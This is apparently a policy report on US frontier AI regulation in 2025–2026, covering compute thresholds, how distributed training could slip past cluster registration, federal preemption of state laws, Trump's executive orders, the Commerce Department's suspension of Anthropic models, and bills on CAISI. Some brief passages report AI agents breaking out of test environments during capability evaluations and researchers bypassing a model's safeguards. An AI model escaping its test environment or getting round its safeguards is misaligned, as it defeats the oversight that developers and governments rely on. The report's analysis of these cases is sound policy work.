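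The Hugging Face attack shows a problem with relying on capability tests alone, because the agents broke out during the kind of test that would determine whether stricter duties applied. A developer needs secure test systems before it learns what the model can do, so some duties have to begin before testing, when only compute, spending or the developer's own forecasts are available. Anthropic and OpenAI have both agreed to let independent evaluators work inside their companies, which would help with models they use for research but do not sell.

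### Registering clusters and splitting training runs

Governments could instead register large groups of chips, as Biden's executive order did with a threshold of 10^20 operations per second. This partly answers the objection that training is only one use of compute, but it does not measure how capable the resulting models are.

Better algorithms also weaken registration. One thousand H100 chips running at half their peak speed would complete a run of 5 × 10^23 operations in about 12 days. Those chips have a hundredth of the capacity that triggered a report under Biden's order. If algorithmic efficiency improved sixfold a year for three years, the same run could produce a model as capable as one that takes 10^26 operations to train today.

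A developer could also divide a large run among several sites. In ordinary training, chips exchange data so often that they need extremely fast connections. *DiLoCo* (Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) described a method in which each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the groups combine their changes. With eight groups, the method matched ordinary training on a small language model while communicating 500 times less. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a related method to train a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, with chips on three continents. That took about 6 × 10^22 operations, less than a thousandth of the American threshold.

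Suppose the laboratory with 120,000 H100 chips places 12,000 at each of ten sites, linked by connections too slow for ordinary training. Each site has a peak speed of about 1.2 × 10^19 operations per second in the 16-bit format, well below 10^20. At 30 per cent of peak speed, the chips together would complete a 10^26-operation run in about 33 days. Biden's order would not have covered these sites, because it counted only machines in a single data centre. The Commerce Department's proposed rule might not have covered them either, if their connections were slower than its minimum of 300 gigabits per second.

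A laboratory would gain nothing by splitting a training run across sites under a law that counts training compute, since every operation counts wherever the chips are. Splitting the run only makes a false report harder to detect, so registration would work better if it covered all the advanced chips a company owns or rents, however they are connected. A company that buys 120,000 chips leaves records with manufacturers, cloud providers and electricity suppliers. A group that needs only 1,000 is much harder to find, and it could avoid attention by renting from several providers under different names.

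This is why backslashN saw Anthropic's disclosure as bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters. Such plans assume that unmonitored chips will stay too weak to train dangerous models for some time. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and methods discovered since then have cut the requirement to a third, a secret project would still need about 10^26 operations to match it, and more to match the newer Fable 5.2. Anthropic has not published the compute used for these models, so these figures are guesses, and a government would have to require the actual figures before it could plan its monitoring around them.

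## The campaign to override state AI laws

California's legislators are considering stricter rules, but Congress can override state AI laws by passing a federal law that conflicts with them or reserves the subject for federal regulation. This power is called preemption, and President Trump and Republican leaders in Congress want to use it against state AI laws. Their two attempts in 2025 failed, so Trump turned to an executive order. A year later, his administration has not overturned any state's law on frontier models, and no court appears to have ruled on one.

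### The moratorium and the 99–1 vote

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The moratorium contained no federal safety rules to replace the state ones. SB 53 and the RAISE Act were still bills at the time.

Republicans chose the budget bill because of the Senate's voting rules. Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to overcome a filibuster, and Republicans had only 53 seats. A budget reconciliation bill needs a simple majority, but it may contain only provisions that mainly affect federal spending or revenue. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas therefore rewrote the ban so that states enforcing AI laws would lose access to new federal broadband funds.

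The plan split the Republican Party. Forty state attorneys general from both parties opposed it, and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee worried about its effect on her state's law against AI imitations of musicians. Blackburn and Cruz agreed on a five-year version, but she soon withdrew her support. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework* (2025). Opposition was weaker than the margin suggests, because Cruz himself voted for removal once he had lost, but he had failed to find the simple majority he needed.

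In November Trump demanded a single federal standard, and House Republican leaders tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed that bill every year for more than six decades, so members often attach unrelated measures to it. But the bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats could block it, and some Republicans also objected. The leaders dropped the idea in early December.

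### What Trump's order can and cannot do

Trump signed his order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), on 11 December 2025. In it, he called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and promised to act against the most onerous state laws until Congress adopted one.

The order cannot displace state law by itself. Under the Constitution, state law yields to federal statutes, treaties and the Constitution itself, but not to a president's policy. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a memorandum from President George W. Bush could not override Texas's limits on repeated criminal appeals, even though Bush was trying to carry out a treaty obligation. Trump had less to rely on, since no treaty or federal statute governs AI models in general. Farmer explains in *Executive Order on AI Policy Sets Up Likely Litigations*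 that the order instead uses the president's authority to direct federal agencies.

Only the Justice Department met its deadline, according to Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom, who reviewed the agencies' progress in June for the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

| What Trump ordered | Deadline | Position on 22 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The Justice Department creates a task force to challenge state AI laws | 10 January 2026 | Created on 9 January |
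| The Commerce Department publishes a list of onerous state laws | 11 March 2026 | Overdue |
| The Commerce Department makes states on the list ineligible for leftover broadband money | 11 March 2026 | Overdue |
| The Federal Trade Commission explains when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws | 11 March 2026 | Overdue |
| The Federal Communications Commission considers a national disclosure standard for AI models | 90 days after the Commerce list | Waiting for the list |
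| White House advisers recommend a preemption law to Congress | None | Published in March |

The funding condition is the order's most direct pressure on states. It applies to the money left in a federal rural broadband programme after states have paid for new connections. Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026) puts the delayed money at about $20 billion. Trump also told other agencies to consider attaching conditions to their grants. A state with an existing AI law that conflicted with the order could keep its grant by signing a binding agreement not to enforce the law while it received the money. California could therefore in effect suspend SB 53 without repealing it.

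Courts might not allow these conditions. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold some highway money from states with a drinking age below 21, but it required such conditions to be clear and related to the purpose of the funding. Drinking by young drivers is obviously related to highways, whereas rural internet cables have little to do with whether a developer must publish a safety framework. Congress had also set the terms of the broadband programme years earlier without mentioning AI laws. Trump acknowledged the difficulty by applying the condition only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

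States have had little to challenge so far. The official in charge of the programme promised guidance on the leftover money for the summer of 2026, but in early September her agency, the NTIA, said that more guidance was not coming soon (Neenan, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*, 2026). By the end of that month, senators from both parties were demanding answers (Roll Call, *Senators press administration for answers on broadband funds*, 2026). Republican states are also waiting for the money, which makes it awkward to use as leverage against California and New York.

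The two regulatory commissions also have limited powers. A national disclosure standard from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) would compete with SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which consist largely of disclosure duties. But the FCC regulates communications such as telephone and broadcast services, and Congress has not expressly given it power over AI models. The Federal Trade Commission was supposed to address state laws that make developers alter a model's "truthful outputs". None of the three frontier laws requires this, and a policy statement would in any case only give the commission's view of existing law.

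Trump's advisers could not recommend that Congress override otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, the state's own use of AI, or "AI compute and data center infrastructure". The last exception probably does not protect compute thresholds, because it seems to concern buildings, power and chips, while a threshold determines which models a safety law covers. The exceptions do not limit the lawsuits or the funding conditions.

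### What the Justice Department has done in court

Trump named only one state law in the order, Colorado's 2024 AI law, as Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) points out. That law aimed to prevent discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. It had no compute threshold and applied to far more companies than SB 53.

xAI sued to block the Colorado law on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department (2026) asked to join the case on 24 April. It argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional differences between racial groups or between the sexes, while permitting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. This was the administration's first court action against a state AI law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s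 xAI Seeks Injunction*.

Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement. On 27 April, the US District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) suspended the case's deadlines until it could rule on an injunction that xAI had yet to request. It did not decide whether the law was constitutional. Jung overstates this order by writing that the court "fully blocked" the law. Colorado's legislators then repealed the law and replaced it with a narrower one. The lawsuit may have hurried them, but they had already postponed the law once and were considering changes before xAI sued.

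It is unclear whether the new task force handled the Colorado case. Jung credits it with the result, but Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* notes that the department did not mention the task force when it announced its intervention. In August the department also filed a statement supporting xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). Such a statement lets the government give its opinion without joining a case.

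Neither case concerned a frontier-AI law. As of early December 2026, the department does not appear to have sued California, New York or Illinois over theirs. Two Republican House members did complain to the Commerce Secretary about New York's RAISE Act in February, two months after Governor Hochul signed it (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, *Reps. Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy send letter*, 2026).

One reason may be a shortage of willing plaintiffs. Jung notes that the government relied on xAI to start the Colorado case and would face greater obstacles if it sued alone. Few companies have much reason to challenge SB 53, because the largest developers already published safety frameworks and Anthropic endorsed the bill. The department's equal-protection argument would not help either, since SB 53 does not regulate discrimination. Lawsuits can also deal with only one law at a time.

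In a memo of 13 October, Attorney General Todd Blanche folded the task force into a new Super Intelligence Task Force, named after the term that Trump now wants agencies to use for AI. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US Justice Department sets up AI task force* that the new group will also lead the department's work on AI fraud and other crimes. Trump's order had called for a team whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state laws. The department has not disclosed how many people will still do that.

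### Interstate commerce

A future challenge to a compute threshold would probably begin with the claim that it burdens trade between states. The Constitution lets Congress regulate interstate commerce, and courts infer that states may not unduly obstruct it even if Congress has passed no law. A state therefore usually cannot favour local companies over outsiders. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), even a neutral law is invalid if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. Arizona had ordered a melon grower to pack its fruit in the state instead of at its plant in California. The grower would have needed a new plant costing about $200,000, mainly so that the boxes could carry Arizona's name.

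Opponents of state AI laws argue that developers cannot sensibly train one model for California and another for Texas, so one state's rules on training govern the whole country. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argues in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that many state proposals have constitutional flaws of this kind. The firm invests in AI companies, so it has an interest in the outcome.

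The main obstacle to this argument is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces. Nearly all the pork its residents ate came from other states, so farmers in Iowa had to change their barns to keep Californian customers. The Supreme Court unanimously held that large practical effects in other states do not by themselves make a law invalid. By five votes to four, it also rejected the claim that the law's costs outweighed its benefits. But six justices kept the balancing test from *Pike*, so a company can still try to prove that a particular AI law's costs are too high for its benefits.

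That would be difficult for the present frontier laws. They apply equally to local and outside companies, and many of the companies that bear the cost of California's law are Californian. A developer can publish one safety framework for the whole country. The states' different deadlines do not conflict, because a company can satisfy both New York and California by reporting incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if they pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), by contrast, Illinois required trucks to have curved mudguards and Arkansas required straight ones. No truck could legally drive in both states without changing its mudguards, and the Court struck down the Illinois rule.

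The CHRO Association's *Trump Issues Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws*, written for senior personnel managers, calls the commerce argument "uncertain" at best. The argument looks weak against SB 53 and the RAISE Act. It would be stronger against SB 27, the Californian proposal to cap the share of compute that companies use for research, because a company would have to change how it used data centres in other states. An emergency order under AB 1 could raise the same problem if it stopped a training run in Texas. California could answer that a dangerous model threatens Californians wherever the developer trains it, but a court would have to weigh a much heavier burden than publishing a report.

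### Compelled speech

Trump told the Commerce Department to look for laws that force AI companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech or compel it. The compute threshold does not itself compel speech, but the duties it triggers include publishing a transparency report and a framework for catastrophic risk.

States can rely on *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), in which the Supreme Court allowed Ohio to make lawyers explain in advertisements that clients might have to pay court costs. Under that decision, the government may require businesses to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about their services if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. The Court narrowed this rule in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), when it sided with anti-abortion pregnancy centres that objected to posting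 a notice about state-funded services, including abortion.

Two 2024 decisions create a bigger problem for SB 53 because they come from the federal appeals court that covers California. *X Corp. v. Bonta* concerned a law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and disinformation. *NetChoice v. Bonta* concerned a law that made online businesses assess whether their services might expose children to harmful material. The court found that both requirements probably violated the First Amendment because they made companies give opinions on contested subjects. The second also pushed companies to restrict lawful content.

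A developer could argue that judging whether a model might help someone build a biological weapon is also an opinion on a contested subject. Researchers do disagree about such risks, so the argument has some merit. California could reply that SB 53, like the rules requiring chemical companies to supply hazard sheets, concerns physical danger from a product and does not require developers to take a position on anyone's lawful speech. Companies also choose their own capability thresholds and safeguards, so they mostly have to describe what they do, which is closer to stating a fact than giving an opinion.

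The speech argument therefore looks stronger than the commerce argument, but it is far from certain to succeed. Even a successful challenge might remove only part of the law, because confidential incident reports to a state office involve no public statement and whistleblower protections do not force a company to say anything.

xAI has used compelled-speech arguments against two other state laws. In the Colorado case it claimed that the state would make developers produce "progressive ideology", as Fox News reported, but the court never reached the question. It also sued over a Californian law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. AI Law Wiki's *DOJ Joins xAI Colorado AI Law Challenge 2026* (2026) lists that law as upheld, though the court appears only to have refused to block it while the case continued. That is mildly encouraging for California, but a summary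 of training data is more plainly factual than an assessment of catastrophic risk.

### One national rule or many state ones

Trump's main policy argument is that 50 sets of rules make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups. This is a reasonable complaint about laws like Colorado's, which could apply to a small company selling software to employers. It fits the three frontier laws poorly, because they all use the same threshold of 10^26 operations, and in California and New York the heavier duties fall only on companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

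Better arguments for a national rule concern expertise, democracy and consistency. The federal government has intelligence on foreign attackers and classified knowledge of weapons, which a state emergency office lacks. Californians also should not necessarily decide how companies train models that the whole country uses. State thresholds may also diverge. If California adopts 10^25 operations while New York keeps 10^26, a developer will have to work out its duties separately in each state.

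Supporters of state laws answer that Congress has had years to act. They also argue that states can test different rules. Comparing New York's 72-hour deadline with California's 15-day one will show whether faster reports are more useful or just less complete, and Congress could copy whichever works better. If one state defines a reportable incident badly, as California seems to have done, another can avoid the mistake. A single federal law with the same mistake would apply it nationwide and might be very hard to amend.

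States have continued to legislate despite the pressure. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) counts 29 states that enacted AI laws in the first half of the year, but suggests that the threat of preemption may have discouraged some others. Support for these laws extends beyond Democrats. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026), a brief for the conservative Institute for Family Studies, treats them as evidence of what Americans want. In September, 26 attorneys general from both parties urged Congress to regulate AI development, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (2026).

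The case for a single national rule depends on what that rule requires. The moratorium of 2025 would have given companies uniformity by removing state safeguards without replacing them. Members of Congress have since drafted bills that combine preemption with federal duties. Anthropic, which supports federal regulation, wants courts to read any preemption clause narrowly.

### Election spending on AI regulation

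The AI industry also tried to influence who would write the federal rules, mainly through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. These super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

Two opposing networks supplied most of the money. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national rule that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, were also among its largest donors. Public First, which has substantial backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Both networks supported Democrats and Republicans.

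Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, who ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher. Leading the Future won, but the result was hardly a vote against AI regulation, because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), citing an analysis by The Intercept, gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million for the race. By either count, the race accounted for more than a quarter of all spending by AI super PACs.

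The networks were more cautious in the general election. By late October only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) attributes the change of tactics to a backlash from both parties. Leading the Future put about $10 million into the general election, mostly in safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million in support of Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won the seat.

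Most of the Republicans either network backed in close races lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites. Democrats won control of Congress, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centres with helping them. That anger was more about electricity bills and local construction than safety tests for frontier models, so legislators can learn little from it about whether voters want a compute threshold.

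Election spending figures that combine the AI and cryptocurrency industries need care, because about two-thirds of the $250 million total came from crypto groups, including $64 million in a single Ohio race. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that the two industries' super PACs had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be decided. They had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. A later analysis, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), shows how a super PAC can inflate its success rate by giving small sums to candidates who were certain to win.

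Leading the Future had just over $20 million left at the end of the campaign, down from about $100 million at its launch in August 2025. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

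## Voluntary testing and export controls under the Trump administration

While President Trump was trying to override state AI laws, his administration began reviewing the most capable models itself. On 2 June 2026 he signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to let the government test their models before release. Ten days later the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models already on the market. Neither step relied on a compute threshold or a new act of Congress.

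The order followed Anthropic's announcement in April that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. The White House had planned to sign an earlier draft in front of technology executives but cancelled the ceremony hours beforehand. The legal publication Lawfare reported that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and other technology leaders had objected by phone. Some critics feared that a voluntary review would become a licensing system. Twelve days after the cancellation, Trump signed a version that cut the government's early access from 90 days to 30.

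### What the order asks of developers

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave the Treasury and the government's main cybersecurity agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model is a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days. The developer can also help choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who receive the model early to fix their own weaknesses.

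The 30-day period ends when the model is released to trusted partners, although many summaries describe it as ending at public release. If a company plans to release its model to trusted partners on 1 September and to the public on 22 September, the government could have the model from 2 August, 51 days before the public.

Under Section 3(c), the order cannot be read as authorizing "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Biden's 2023 order required companies to provide information but not their models, which Trump's order asks them to provide voluntarily.

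### Which models the order covers

The order relies on a capability threshold known only to the government and contains no compute figure. It directs officials to build a classified set of tests for hacking ability and to set the score at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then designates models after consulting other officials.

Officials described the finished framework to selected companies on 4 August but did not publish it. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. Coverage therefore seems to depend largely on officials' discretion.

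A capability test can cover the efficient models that the state laws miss. But a developer cannot run a classified test on a model before building it, so the developer may not know until late in development whether the order covers the model.

The review also comes late, since Axios reported that officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. During the review, companies would have to limit their employees' access to the model, keep it in a high-security environment and log who used it. These precautions would do little about dangers that arise before the review, such as the escape of OpenAI's agents from a test environment in July.

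Open-weight models are exempt, but Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* that officials told companies they were considering extending the framework to such models.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. To comply, the company shut off both models for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

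The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic later attributed the directive to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic said that the method amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and that the demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. The company warned that applying this standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments", since no developer can make safeguards that nobody can bypass.

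Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the problem, and the government has not published its evidence, so it is hard to judge whether the withdrawal was justified. Anthropic did not object to the government having such a power, but it wanted Congress to create one with a transparent process based on technical facts.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June. In a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), he told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to export either model. The company began restoring access to Fable 5 on 1 July, while the government cleared Mythos 5 for release to American organisations.

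### Whether using a model counts as an export

Besides its powers over individual companies and emerging technologies, Commerce cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses.

*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, identifies several weaknesses in this legal basis. The regulation concerns users linked to military intelligence in particular countries, including China and Russia, but the letter covered foreign nationals from every country. Commerce did not explain what military-intelligence use the models made possible. Anthropic might also have been able to invoke an exception for widely available software.

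The larger difficulty is that a customer who uses a closed model never receives its weights. Export law treats some disclosures inside the United States as exports. Giving controlled source code to a Chinese engineer in California, for instance, counts as an export to China. But the company must actually "release" the technology, and Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security explained in 2016 that potential access is not enough. The bureau has also traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

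Commerce could argue that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing. The essay compares this to reconstructing source code from a finished program. Engineers can sometimes do that, yet the rules on releases inside the country exclude finished programs, so the possibility of laborious copying has not been enough to make access an export.

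Under another theory, raised by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, a model's answer counts as controlled technology if it contains information needed to develop a controlled item. That might justify blocking instructions for a particular weapon, but Commerce restricted each model as a whole. Commerce's case was strongest for foreign employees with direct access to the weights, because giving someone the weights probably releases the technology.

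Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in federal court on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which may leave the court with nothing to decide. If so, officials could use the same legal theory again without knowing whether it is lawful. Biden's AI Diffusion Rule would have given Commerce a formal category for controlling model weights, but the Trump administration had rescinded it.

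### OpenAI's limited release

OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6, but on 26 June, while Anthropic's models were still unavailable, it released the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news" and said the company had made it at the government's request.

OpenAI cooperated but did not want such a process to become "the long-term default", according to RANE (2026), a risk intelligence firm. RANE also warned that restrictions on American models could help Chinese competitors. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. The delay lasted less than two weeks, but the government influenced the public release date and the choice of first users.

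### The argument that this is licensing

Adam Conner, a vice-president at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these events amount to a licensing system. He made the case at greater length in August, in the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published by Lawfare in October, applies the label to a framework whose coverage remains unknown.

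Conner accepts that no single step created a licence, but considers the programme "voluntary" in name only. The government now sets the standard a model must meet, influences who gets it first and can decide when the public may use it. A developer can in theory decline a review, but it has seen Commerce remove a competitor's products from the market overnight.

Several writers on the right agree. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6 confirm an earlier warning that the order would lead to involuntary licensing. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Semafor that the system looked "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's.

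The administration rejects this description. According to the law firm King & Spalding, the White House wrote on social media that it was not conducting oversight of AI models, because such "government overreach" would chill free speech and innovation. The administration can also cite section 3(c) of the order. The International Center for Law & Economics, which had opposed SB 1047, gave the order qualified support in *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026). Its scholar Kristian Stout welcomed the rejection of mandatory licensing but warned that secret tests could still turn officials into gatekeepers.

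Just Security, a law and policy journal, points out that even without the disclaimer, Trump could not have created a mandatory licence by this order, because he cited no statute that would allow one. The disclaimer also applies only to the order's section on frontier models, so it did not stop the Commerce Department from using export law ten days later.

Anthropic says it worked with the government for weeks to test Fable's safeguards before launch, so the directive was not simply a penalty for refusing a review. This qualifies Conner's description of the administration as punishing companies that do not comply with its requests. Developers' position is arguably worse than Conner suggests, since cooperating before a release does not protect them from a withdrawal afterwards.

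The term "licensing" fits what happened to the leading laboratories in June 2026. One company needed a licence before foreigners could use its models, and another waited for official approval before a full launch. But a licensing law would normally give applicants published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal, and these developers had to accept official control without those protections. Outsiders cannot tell how much the same pressure has shaped later releases, because the framework is secret.

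### The cost of secret criteria

Companies outside the August briefings do not know what they would be expected to do under the framework, so they may not volunteer, as Semafor reported. They also cannot judge whether a planned model will need a month of review or whether their foreign customers could count as trusted partners. Large developers with government contacts can ask officials, but a start-up may not learn that its model is a concern until an official contacts it.

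Conner also asks whether developers may still share unreleased models with foreign governments. The answer affects safety as well as trade, because Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards.

The public cannot check whether officials treat competing companies alike. Conner imagines the government giving a new model to the Republican National Committee before an election but not to the Democratic National Committee, or approving a model from a company in which the president's family had invested while blocking a rival's. He offers no evidence that either has happened, but people outside the programme could not easily find out if it had. The order gives companies and citizens no right to enforce its terms in court.

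In June, officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests advanced models, to stop publishing its reviews while the administration carried out the order. Gizmodo, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported the instruction and described a fight inside the White House over who should examine new models.

The government has good reason to keep some of the tests secret, because published questions could end up in training data and detailed results might show attackers which weaknesses a model can exploit. These risks do not justify hiding which kinds of model qualify, how long a review takes or how a company can contest a decision, since the government could publish all of that without revealing any tests.

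In September, more than two dozen groups from the left and right asked for the framework's release (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). In October, Democrats in Congress were still pressing the White House for answers (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). The White House does not appear to have published the framework by early December.

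### The bill to put CAISI into law

Congress has considered a more open version of voluntary testing. CAISI began under Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and no statute requires the government to keep it. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) on 18 June with one Democratic and three Republican co-sponsors. The House Science Committee approved the bill 29 to 0 a week later.

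The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would rename CAISI the Center for AI Security and Innovation and keep it within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's standards agency. The centre would have to offer developers voluntary agreements to test models for risks, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. It would also compare American systems with those of foreign adversaries and take part in any White House process on AI policy. Taking part in that process would make it harder for a president to leave CAISI out of decisions, as Trump's order largely did by having the NSA designate models.

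| Subject | Trump's order | H.R. 9363 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides which models to cover | The director of the NSA | CAISI's director, in coordination with other agencies |
| Basis for coverage | Classified tests of hacking ability | A published definition based on characteristics and capabilities |
| Participation by developers | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Power to block a release | None | None |
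| Duration | Until a president revokes it | Five years from enactment |

The bill gives no compute figure. The director would have 180 days to write the definition, and the word "characteristics" is broad enough for it to include training compute. Even if it did, exceeding the figure would impose no duty on the developer.

Developers could refuse testing and ignore CAISI's standards. CAISI would have no power to make or enforce rules, and it could choose whether to publish its evaluations. It would need a company's consent to disclose information the company had supplied, and no federal, state or local government could use that information to regulate the company's related activities. If a developer gave CAISI evidence that its model could disable a power grid, California could not base an order on that evidence, though it could presumably act on evidence it had obtained itself. This protection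 might persuade companies to be candid, but it would also prevent authorities from acting on the best evidence of danger.

The bill authorises $20 million a year for CAISI, double the maximum Congress provided for 2026, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately. Obernolte called the amount "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He also withdrew a proposal to lift the limit of 15 specially paid technical experts. The House Science Committee added work on standards for AI agents and on trends in AI systems that carry out AI research.

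The bill would codify CAISI's mandate for only five years unless Congress renewed it. It would not repeal Trump's order or limit the use of export controls, so a developer that completed CAISI's tests could still have to negotiate with the NSA or could receive a letter from Commerce.

The full House does not appear to have voted on H.R. 9363 by early December 2026. If the bill does not become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Obernolte has also drafted a much broader bill with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Mollenkamp reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* that the draft would write CAISI into law and impose binding duties on the largest developers.

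## The FRONTIER Act and rival bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026. If passed, it would be the first general federal statute on AI models in the United States, with a threshold of 10^26 operations. It would also displace much of what California, New York and Illinois now require of frontier developers.

### Two earlier bills

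Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues from both parties introduced S. 5616, the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act, on 19 December 2024. It would have created an office in the Commerce Department to review how developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations guarded against biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats. The bill expired two weeks later, when that Congress ended and Romney retired.

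In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would bar developers from releasing a model trained with more than 10^26 operations unless they took part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition of the models covered, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. A joint resolution must pass both chambers and go to the president, like an ordinary bill, so updating the threshold would be about as hard as passing a new law.

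Neither bill became law. Some members have proposed narrower measures. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes one, a House bill of 25 June 2026 that would require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities.

### From the June draft to the July bill

The FRONTIER Act began as part of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a much longer discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in early June. The draft's 45 sections also covered schools, labour statistics and research funding. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI describes the draft as a bargain between the two. Obernolte, a Republican who had supported the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws, accepted real federal duties for developers in return for broad preemption for three years, which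 Trahan, a Democrat who had favoured strong oversight, accepted.

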